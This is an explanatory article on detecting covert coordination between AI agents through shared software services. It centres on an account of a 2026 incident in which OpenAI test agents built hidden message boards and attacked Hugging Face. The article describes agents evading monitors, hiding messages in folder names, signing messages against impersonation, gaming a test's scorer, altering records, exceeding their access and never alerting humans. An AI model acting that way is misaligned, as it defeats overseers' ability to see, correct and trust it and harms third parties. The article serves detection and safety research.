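# Detecting covert coordination by AI agents through ordinary software-as-a-service tools

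## Agents, shared tools and hidden messages

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools over many steps. Many of those tools are software as a service (SaaS), which a provider runs and customers use over the internet, such as a hosted calendar, a document editor or a ticket tracker. These services let people see each other's work. Agents now write to them too, and other agents may later read what they write. Covert coordination is when agents use these services to pass information or act together without their overseers' knowledge and against their wishes. Work on detecting it draws on computer security, the study of hidden messages and AI safety research. The subject became a practical one in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing and had meant to keep apart found each other on an unsanctioned message board inside a package repository (a store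 of ready-made software components), according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### From a tool call to a message

A language model only produces text. To let it act, the operator (the organisation that runs the agent) writes an application around the model and gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, describes the process as a loop. The model outputs a structured request with a tool's name and inputs, and the application runs the operation and puts the result into the next prompt. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation instead, and the operator's application usually gets a record of it afterwards.

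The model therefore uses tools only through a program that can log or refuse its requests, which helps a monitor. But the tool's result goes into the same prompt as the agent's instructions, so whatever somebody wrote into the tool becomes the model's input.

AI agents can pass information to each other through a ticket tracker such as Atlassian's Jira. Atlassian's *Supported tools* lists the operations open to agents, which include fetching a ticket, editing its fields, adding a comment and reading its change history. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug and adds the comment "Fixed the crash on empty orders." Later, an agent that writes release notes fetches the ticket. The comment enters its prompt, and the release notes mention empty orders. Nobody connected the two agents, and neither had to know that the other existed. Atlassian promotes a similar arrangement in *Your Jira board just got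 a new kind of teammate*, where a coding agent posts its progress on a ticket and a later change in the ticket's status starts a second agent that drafts the release notes. The agents may also belong to different people. In the setting of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), Alice's assistant drafts a handoff document and Bob's assistant reads it, although the two assistants have no direct connection.

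All of this is ordinary office work, but the path that carried a harmless comment could carry any other text. Anything that one agent can write to and another can read is a channel, including calendar entries, shared documents and code repositories. A ticket also has many writable parts besides its comments, such as work logs, links and attachments, so a monitor that reads only the comment thread misses the rest.

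*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test of whether agents would use such a channel if nobody told them it was one. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a store for notes, which the prompt presented as the agent's own workspace. Two of them held complementary halves of one calculation, so each needed a number that only the other could work out. No prompt mentioned other agents. Two researchers ran an extension on separately built versions of the test. With a shared store, both agents in the pair gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs on one version and 47 of 50 on the other. With a private store and an otherwise identical set-up, they did so in none.

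The prompt told agents to check their workspace again before submitting, and this instruction had a large effect. When the researchers deleted it, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, in both versions. Results also varied by model. In the first laboratory's main study, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents read each other's entries in all 40 valid runs, Claude Sonnet 5 agents in 2 of 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents in none. Most of that difference came from whether a model wrote down its intermediate result at all.

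The experiment counted cases where one agent read another's entry, which does not show that either meant to communicate. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their results under the same name. One of them read the other's number, judged it wrong and submitted its own. The task text also supplied the labels that paired agents used for their notes, which made each other's entries easy to recognise. The result is good evidence that a shared store is enough for information to pass between agents, but Abrahamsson and colleagues leave open whether any agent wrote a note for another to find.

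### Open messages, disguised messages and no messages

People use "covert coordination" for situations that call for quite different detectors.

Agents may write to each other in plain language on a message board that nobody approved. OpenAI's agents did this in 2026. Anyone who opens such a board can read it, so the difficulty is knowing that it exists. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) separately records, for every connection between agents, whether an agent had permission to use it, whether the agent did use it, and whether the agent created or repurposed it. It treats a connection missing from the records as unknown rather than absent. For instance, version history would not reveal that agents had turned a package cache into a message channel.

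Agents may instead disguise their messages and send them through an approved place. Hiding the existence of a message inside innocent-looking content is called steganography, and *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) uses "secret collusion" for agents that coordinate this way. A monitor can look in the right place and read every comment on a ticket, yet find only remarks about a bug.

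Agents can also coordinate without sending each other anything. Motwani and colleagues cite work by Calvano and colleagues in which simple programs learned to collude by trial and error, with no explicit channel between them. A monitor then has nothing to intercept and has to look at results, such as prices that stay above competitive levels.

Disguised messages are easy to mistake for coordination without messages. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, imagines suppliers' agents that rig an auction through a shared habit in how they word or time their bids, and describes this as needing no explicit message. But the habit carries information, if only a few bits, so such bids belong with disguised messages and give statistical tests a signal to look for.

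### Leaks, and agents under someone else's direction

Coordination is also different from leakage, in which information reaches someone with no right to it. One agent can cause a leak alone, for example by pasting a customer's bank details into a ticket that outside contractors can open. In coordination, what one agent does depends on what another does, in a way their overseers did not allow. Two agents that always approve each other's code changes are coordinating even if no confidential information passes between them. Investigators can trace a leak by following the data, but to find coordination they have to compare agents, because one agent's record may show nothing on its own.

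Because tool results enter an agent's prompt as text, an outsider who can write to a ticket may be able to plant instructions for any agent that reads it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) warns that in a shared environment one malicious entry can affect every agent that reads from it. Several agents may then start behaving in the same odd way at the same time without having coordinated, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of collusion until someone has checked what the agents had all read.

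Agents can also arrive at secret collusion with no outsider involved, and Motwani and colleagues argue that this takes no intention to deceive. They split an agent's objective *J* into a main goal *g*, such as the value of an investment portfolio, and side conditions *h*, such as not committing fraud, so that *J* = *g* + *h*. Suppose that collusion raises *g* whether or not it is secret, and that *h* falls only when an overseer catches the agents. Secret collusion then brings the gain without the penalty and scores higher than either honest work or open collusion, so training that rewards a high *J* pushes agents towards it. This result depends on the collusion staying secret. If a detector catches it often enough, and the penalty is large enough, honest work scores higher.

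### The confinement problem and the prisoners' problem

Computer scientists studied the leakage half of this subject long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the program passes nothing back to its owner. In his best-known example, the program varies the bill, which the owner must see, so that it carries information about the customer. A strict format for bills reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into storage that another program can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were never intended to carry information, such as the load a program puts on the machine. Complete isolation would stop every leak, but he thought it impractical. He proposed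 instead that the customer should determine whatever the program feeds into its legitimate and covert channels, much as a buyer's purchase order fixes the price in advance. A less demanding option was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. He also noted that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a badly done job, which leaves the customer with wrong output as evidence.

A comment on a ticket is storage in Lampson's scheme. He set storage aside as fairly easy to police once someone has identified every kind the system offers. Identifying them all is a large part of the work for a company whose agents use many online services, each with many writable fields.

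Limiting the rate of a leak may also give less protection against AI agents than against ordinary programs. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that an ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a record, while an agent that reasons about consequences can choose it. Revealing whether a person has a certain diagnosis takes one bit. On his account, limiting leakage still limits harm if the sender does not reason strategically, if sender and receiver lack the common ground to settle on the same damaging fact, or if the channel is too small to carry that fact. The argument is theoretical and the paper reports no experiment. How often real agents share enough common ground is an open question.

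The study of messages hidden from a guard who reads them goes back to Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, who posed the prisoners' problem in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages as long as he can read everything, and he hopes to trick one of them with a forgery. The prisoners agree, provided they can check that a message really comes from the other, and they try to hide their plan in letters that seem harmless. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, called such a path a subliminal channel because the warden cannot detect it even though it runs in the open. The problem came out of arms control. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalled a 1978 American proposal that would have let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood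 in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The scheme relied on digitally signed messages, and Simmons realised that such signatures could carry other information besides proof of who had sent them.

Simmons's warden can both read and forge the prisoners' messages. Modern overseers can likewise watch the traffic between agents, or pose as a fellow agent and see whether anyone answers. Schroeder de Witt expects posing to fail once agents can verify who is writing to them, as Simmons's prisoners insisted on being able to do.

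### What a monitor can see, and who can see it

An agent monitor has up to five kinds of evidence. Network traffic records show which machines contacted which services, when, and how much data moved. An audit log is a service's own record of which account did what to which object. Written content is the text of comments, documents and code. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is what a model writes before it acts or answers. Internal activations are the numbers a model computes as it runs.

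| Evidence | The agent's operator | The SaaS provider | Another organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | From its own machines | To and from its own service | Only its own |
| Audit logs | The part the provider offers to customers | Yes | Only for its own accounts |
| Written content | What its agents send and its accounts can open | Usually | Only what others share with it |
| Written reasoning | As far as the model's developer supplies it | No | No |
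| Internal activations | Only if it runs the model itself | No | No |

The table applies when the three parties are separate companies, and it omits the model's developer. An operator that rents a model over the internet never has the model's activations, and may get only a summary of its reasoning or no reasoning at all.

Each kind of evidence has gaps, even for those who can see it. Services such as Jira encrypt their traffic, so someone monitoring the network can see that a machine contacted Atlassian but can't read the comment it sent. Atlassian says Jira logs every agent action on the ticket, but logs record actions by account, so a message that an agent posts through an engineer's account is attributed to the engineer. For this reason, *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* treats its count of agents' messages as a lower bound. Content can also be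 hidden within a single company. Atlassian told customers that only the person who assigns a ticket to an agent can see the agent's work on it until that person shares the work.

A company can see much less of another company's agents than of its own. Ghanem starts from the fact that no organisation can look inside another's models, so it can observe only messages, tool calls and their timing, and often not all of those. An outsider needs an invitation to see more. After the July 2026 incident, for example, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, sent investigators to work on OpenAI's premises over six days.

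### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each case a suspicion score and flag the cases above some threshold. Suppose an operator tests one on 10,100 recorded agent runs, including 100 that researchers set up to contain secret collusion. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent runs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

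The true-positive rate is the share of colluding runs that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent runs that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Innocent runs are so much more common that 100 of the 180 alarms are false, even with a false-positive rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold would catch more colluding runs but also flag more innocent ones.

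AUROC, which doesn't depend on a fixed threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen guilty case scores above a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two guilty cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three innocent cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The guilty case scores higher in five of the six guilty–innocent pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

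A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most collusion at the very low false-positive rates a busy operator can tolerate, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold. Ghanem therefore fixes the false-positive rate first, at 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The detector scores a set of runs known to be innocent, and the threshold is set so that only that share of them score above it. The true-positive rate at that threshold can then be used to compare detectors, as long as the agents' everyday work still resembles the innocent runs used to set the threshold.

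## The message board OpenAI's agents built in 2026

From May to July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart wrote to each other inside Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog. In July, hundreds of them used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools picked up signs of this several times before anyone stopped it. OpenAI later published a timeline of what its monitors detected and what its responders did, and outside investigators analysed most of the messages, so the incident can be used to study detection.

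OpenAI ran this copy of Artifactory itself, inside its research network. JFrog also sells a hosted version, but it was not involved in the incident. The channel was therefore an ordinary developer tool and not a SaaS product. This gave OpenAI an advantage because it ran the tool as well as operating the agents and developing the models, so in principle it had access to every kind of evidence about the agents.

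### Notes in a permitted place

OpenAI trains and tests agents in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. Agents often need software packages, which Artifactory supplied from inside the network so that the sandboxes did not have to contact public package stores. Agents needed a login to fetch packages, and OpenAI gave many of them the same one.

The earliest file that OpenAI has confirmed an agent wrote to the repository in 2026 dates from 20 April. The first message followed on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes while exploring the repository, and over time they added their own. According to OpenAI, the agents built this board using only the shared login, without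 exploiting any security flaw.

An alarm for forbidden access would not have gone off, because a permitted account had written a file to a permitted service. The shared login also made the agents harder to tell apart in an audit log. If agent A saves a note and agent B opens it from a separate account, the log shows a connection between two agents that should have none. When both use the same account, those two entries look like one user saving a file and reopening it. To tell the agents apart, an investigator needs other evidence, such as a record of which sandbox sent each request.

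OpenAI later investigated how the habit began. It trains its leading models to hand work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool, and it believes some models carried this behavior over to settings where the tool was switched off. During training, agents sometimes left notes in shared infrastructure as a memory aid or a test, and agents that found the notes inferred that other agents were present. Abrahamsson and colleagues created similar circumstances with their shared store for notes.

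OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs for the model that did most of the attacking. During the run, more serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply, but the overall rate stayed roughly level, so a monitor that only counted messages would have shown almost no change.

### Warnings in May, June and early July

Around 26 May, about two weeks after the first post, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. By then agents had found a way to reach it through Artifactory, partly with information from the board. OpenAI's report describes no action in response to what the team saw. By 17 June agents were holding two-way exchanges on a second copy of Artifactory.

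On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a machine tries many network ports to find which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

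Detection had worked in the narrow sense that a tool flagged the behaviour and people identified it correctly. OpenAI does not explain the advice, but a port sweep is easy to excuse in a test that asks agents to break into software. Normal runs already looked like attacks, so responders had little basis for telling when something was wrong. Cooperation between separate runs was a clearer sign of trouble, because nothing in ExploitGym called for it. However, the alert was not about cooperation, and OpenAI has begun to write rules for escalating such cases only since the incident.

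The next warning came late on 4 July, when the volume of activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised user and other signs that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' logins. By early on 6 July it had a new copy running. It also removed the shared login from new runs and restricted the requests agents could make. Security tests resumed on 7 July.

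The responders repaired a server after finding a break-in on it. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not yet know about the message board or why the messages mattered, although responders had identified the board about a week earlier.

### The second board

OpenAI had emptied the server, but the models retained what they had learned. Most of the later agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that had trained during the weeks when the first board existed. On 8 July, a day after testing resumed, its agents began leaving messages in the new copy of Artifactory. This time they put the messages in folder names instead of inside files, so software that scanned only file contents would have missed them.

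METR and Redwood Research investigated this second board from inside OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces it to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. The agent noticed that other agents were using the same Artifactory and, late on 8 July, posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. One newcomer wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" The agent that started this board did not know that a smaller one had started elsewhere in Artifactory about five hours earlier, so agents had set up the two boards independently.

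By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched had used the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined.

The agents also divided up work. One acted as coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. The coordinator would have stood out to a monitor that could see who was writing to whom. Agents also settled on standard words for claiming a job, asking others to wait and objecting to a plan.

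Most messages were in heavily abbreviated English, and Wijk and colleagues found individual messages hard to understand without the surrounding context. Other agents often seemed to understand them at once, even terse ones such as the founder's first post. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. Schroeder de Witt's argument about limiting leaks depends on how much common ground real agents have, and the agents' apparent understanding of these messages is some evidence that copies of one model have a lot.

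On 13 July one agent reported that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check the sender. By the end of that day at least 19 agents had published the keys needed for checking, and they had sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent acted on a signature without verifying it. An overseer trying to pose as a fellow agent, as Simmons's warden hoped to do, would have found it harder on 13 July than on 9 July, before the signing began.

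No agent told a human what was going on. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. A few posted their concerns on the board instead, as if it were in charge. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) included the lack of reports in its list. Overseers cannot rely on an agent to raise the alarm, even when about 1,200 are taking part.

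### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did, although it had far less access to the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a detection system in which a language model separates real signals from daily noise in security records. The company spotted the intrusion because several of these signals fitted together.

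Hugging Face followed this with a much more detailed timeline on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents took their first action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and their last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. They carried out roughly 17,600 actions in that period, most on a single day.

Much of the attack happened over a weekend. OpenAI dates its agents' first commands on Hugging Face's machines to Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face shut the agents out on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that part of the delay came between an alarm being raised and a person seeing it.

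During the attack, agents used public datasets on Hugging Face's own platform as a command-and-control channel, sending instructions to the machines they had taken over and collecting the results. Those machines normally processed datasets, so a connection between one of them and a dataset was not suspicious in itself. A defender would have had to ask who had created the dataset and why the machine was writing to it. Agents also shared files with each other through Hugging Face datasets and an outside storage account, where no monitor on Artifactory could have detected them.

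Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were behind the attack, but not whose they were or which model they ran on. Unexpectedly, the commercial language models it first used to investigate would not process the attackers' commands, because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

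The different settings may explain much of why Hugging Face reacted sooner. An intruder on its production machines was clearly abnormal, and its security staff were responsible for removing intruders. OpenAI's responders were looking at a test environment where agents were supposed to break into software.

### The alarm of 19 July

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged unusual identity and permission requests from Artifactory's roles. The cause was a separate episode in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had picked up material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, so information could pass between agents that never ran at the same time.

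Responders saw no link to Hugging Face at first. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and blocked all further ExploitGym runs. They also found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up. According to the software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. Other evidence supported this conclusion. Hugging Face had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory during its investigation, and both companies had found the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July.

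The attack had ended a week earlier, so OpenAI's response came too late to limit the damage at Hugging Face. Many of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face had locked out the rest on 13 July.

A port sweep, a server outage and some odd permission requests, all side effects of the agents' activity, set off OpenAI's automatic alarms. None of the alarms concerned messages between agents. Agents that wrote less and did not probe the network might have triggered none of them, although OpenAI says that the reasoning monitors it has since deployed would have caught the first relevant activity. Only the team in late May and the responders of 27 June are known to have seen the board before 19 July, and neither sighting led OpenAI to shut it down.

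### Rebuilding the conversation

Investigators first had to find the agents' messages among about 20 million files and folders in the part of Artifactory that held the main board. This was easier because the agents began their messages with the same two letters, probably to put them at the top of a listing. About 1.2 million entries carried this marker, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. Once the fragments were reassembled, there were about 6,000 files and roughly 63,000 separate messages.

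The investigators also checked the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. Judging by a random sample, over 90% of these entries seemed to come from attempts to cheat on security tests, and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. OpenAI could have noticed a problem in this part of Artifactory without reading any messages, because agents were hardly using it for its intended purpose.

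The messages alone did not show what the agents that wrote them were trying to do or who acted on them, so Wijk and colleagues matched them to transcripts, each of which records one agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. A later search looked instead for any ExploitGym transcript from the same week that contained the board's location followed by the two-letter marker. It found 1,196 transcripts and raised coverage to a bit over 90%.

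To estimate how much of the board's activity came from the agents in their collection, the investigators drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and looked for the action that had produced each one. They found the action for 93 messages. For another six they found the likely author but not the action, mostly because part of the transcript was missing, and for one they found no author. They conclude that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. With one unattributed message in 100, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%, so the sample supports a figure of about 95% or more.

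These figures cover only the main board, but agents also left messages in other parts of Artifactory and on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through Artifactory during the period. The investigators thought this plausible but did not check it carefully. Both the collection of messages and the later search for transcripts relied on the marker, so an agent that communicated without it could be missing from both. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up several kinds of improvised board since at least May.

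Most actions in the transcripts had no timestamp. The investigators estimated the times from clock readings the agents had seen, for instance in the output of a command. They tested the method by hiding each of about 139,000 known times in turn and predicting it from the readings around it. The median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Stretches with many clock readings were overrepresented in the test, so the order of events is less certain where readings were sparse.

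Agents also altered some of the records in small tests, which appear in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators cannot rule out other changes they missed.

The three investigators could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on. The model made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and it once summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying deliberately, but they are not confident that they would have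 noticed if it had.

The counts of messages and agents on the board come largely from text searches, which other people could repeat on the same data. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts, under a definition that included clearly related preparation such as looking for Hugging Face logins. The accounts of what agents were thinking depend most on the model's judgement.

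### Which agents took part

Agents usually came to the board while working on tasks they could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If that figure counts distinct tasks, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that in roughly 30% to 40% of cases the software cannot be exploited through the specified flaw.

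Wijk and colleagues describe how impossible tasks led agents to each other. An agent with an impossible task looks for other ways to pass. Because the tasks concern flaws in existing software, it often thinks of downloading a different version of the program. It then goes to the package repository, where it finds traces of other agents. The first board began in a similar way, with a training task that depended on a file the agent could not get.

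OpenAI also found that agents that could reason for longer were more likely to take part. It had set a range of limits on reasoning, some far higher than in its public products. The effect of longer reasoning is hard to separate from that of unsolvable tasks, because an agent with an impossible task may continue until its budget runs out, which gives it more time to find the board.

The choice of model may have mattered too. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. But that share also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, and OpenAI withheld some of those numbers.

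Without reading anything an agent has written, an operator can usually find out how long it has been running and whether any model has ever solved its task. If staff can review only a few runs, it is sensible to start with long runs on unsolved tasks. However, the finding comes from one test and mostly one model, and agents doing ordinary office work may have other reasons to contact each other.

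### Who set the terms of the investigation

OpenAI had a large say in what METR and Redwood could examine and publish. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. The agreed questions did not cover the boards of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI requested one of the seven questions, about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. It also limited the investigators to 30 excerpts of raw reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

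Wijk and colleagues partly concede the objection that the company under investigation decided where the investigators would look. They write that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions on the questions they were asked, and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where noted in the report.

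The course of the investigation supports them to some extent. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. The investigators' early drafts warned that they had too little data to be confident, and OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them the larger set of transcripts. Without that set, they would not have discovered that agents had altered records.

Their defence applies only to questions within the agreed scope, which excluded OpenAI's handling of its alarms. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The public has only OpenAI's own account of what its staff saw in May and why they let the run continue on 27 June.

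## How malware that uses calendars and documents is found

The agents that attacked Hugging Face sent their orders through its public datasets. Human intruders have used calendars, spreadsheets and file-sharing sites in much the same way for more than a decade, so security teams have had time to develop ways to find them. Most of these methods detect unusual behavior, such as a program opening a calendar when it has no reason to, so they work less well on an agent whose job includes using the calendar.

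### Living off the land

Living off the land means carrying out an intrusion with legitimate tools that the victim already has and trusts. An intruder might use the program that administrators use to run commands on other people's machines, so antivirus software has no strange file to recognise. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries explain how to respond in *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques* (2024). CISA's own teams often use these techniques when they break into networks to test them, and defenders rarely notice.

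The same idea applies to online services outside the victim's own machines. Malware has to fetch instructions and deliver results somewhere, and defenders can block a server that the attacker runs once they learn its address. But when malware uses a Google calendar, the infected machine contacts Google, as most other machines in the office already do, and encryption hides what passes between them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Web Service* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists 56 groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have communicated through such services. Its examples include destructive attacks in Poland in 2025 that used Dropbox and the text-sharing site Pastebin.

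Companies may find it difficult to respond by blocking a particular service because they use so many of these services for business, according to MITRE advice that Glexia's *T1102* reproduces. Blocking an address has the same drawback, because one Google address can serve both the company's calendars and the intruder's. CISA also found that many companies approve whole ranges of addresses belonging to a cloud provider, even though anyone, including an attacker, can rent space there.

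Blocking a service such as Google Calendar is more practical for a single machine than for a whole company. CISA recommends that databases and other back-end servers have no internet access by default, and that servers which need it can reach only essential destinations. Blocking Google Calendar on a payroll database disrupts nothing because the database has no reason to contact it, but an agent that schedules meetings does have a reason to.

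### How common the practice is

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Yao, Fuller and colleagues, USENIX Security 2023) measured how much malware uses online services. The study's tool runs a malicious program, feeds it simulated network replies and follows what the program does with them. Following the replies was necessary because malware often contacts a well-known website only to check that the internet connection works.

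The researchers randomly selected 3,000 Windows malware samples from VirusTotal, a service to which people submit suspicious files, with 1,000 for each year from 2020 to 2022. The number that communicated only with legitimate online services rose from 53 in 2020 to 141 in 2021 and 173 in 2022. The researchers then added 7,000 samples that Netskope, a security company, suspected of abusing such services. Among all 10,000 samples, they confirmed 893 that did so. These came from 97 malware families and abused 29 services. Google Drive was the most commonly abused, and 263 of the 893 samples used it to fetch more programs to run.

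About 32% of Netskope's suspects were malicious programs that had contacted the services only to test the connection, not to receive orders. A detector that treats every contact with a popular service as a hidden channel would therefore make many mistakes even if it examined only malware.

The security company Recorded Future counted malware families rather than samples and got a higher figure. At least 25% of more than 400 families had abused legitimate web services over two years, according to SC Media's *Web services increasingly leveraged in malware attacks*. Both counts are several years old, so they show that the practice was already common before AI agents began to use the same services in large numbers, but not how common it is now.

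### From CALENDAR to TOUGHPROGRESS

Malware was using calendars by 2013. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), a security company's report on a Chinese espionage group, listed among the group's tools a program called CALENDAR, which communicated through events in Google Calendar, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *CALENDAR* (2017). Mandiant found that the group stayed in a victim's network for nearly a year on average, and that the victims' network monitoring rarely recorded or identified the theft of data. Those findings cover all of the group's tools, so they don't show whether CALENDAR was harder to detect than the rest.

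Google found a similar case more than a decade later, in late October 2024, when it discovered a hacked government website that was spreading malware to other government bodies (Paganini, 2025, *China-linked APT41 used Google Calendar as C2 to control its TOUGHPROGRESS malware*). The malware, which Google named TOUGHPROGRESS and attributed to the Chinese state-sponsored group APT41, used Google Calendar events for command and control.

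Google disclosed the case in May 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hacking Group APT41 Exploits Google Calendar to Target Governments*, Google developed custom fingerprints (patterns typical of this attacker's activity) to find and take down the calendars that APT41 controlled. It also disrupted the group's projects in Workspace, Google's office software. It notified the affected organisations and gave them samples of the malware's network traffic so that they could look for the same traffic in their own records.

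Two later investigations began on the victims' machines. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware that the company's incident responders discovered in July 2025, after intruders had been inside an organisation for several months. The responders noticed that some software-development programs were loading unusual components, and they found the malware by searching for other programs that did the same. The malware collected its orders from a service that OpenAI offers to developers and left its results there, without using OpenAI's models. Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled the account and access key that the intruders were believed to have used.

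Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) describes a larger campaign that used Google Sheets. The first sign was an alert on a customer's server, where an odd program had obtained full administrator rights and was checking that it had them. By 18 February 2026, Google had confirmed 53 victims in 42 countries and suspected infections in at least 20 other countries. It linked the campaign to a group it had tracked since 2017 and suspected of working for China.

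As far as the public accounts show, none of these three recent investigations started with someone noticing strange traffic to a calendar, a spreadsheet or OpenAI. One reason to expect this, according to CISA, is that traces on a machine usually remain until someone deletes them, while network traffic is lost unless a sensor records it. But three cases are not many, and Microsoft and Google both sell security products that monitor machines, which may affect the kinds of cases they find and publish.

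### Knowing what is normal

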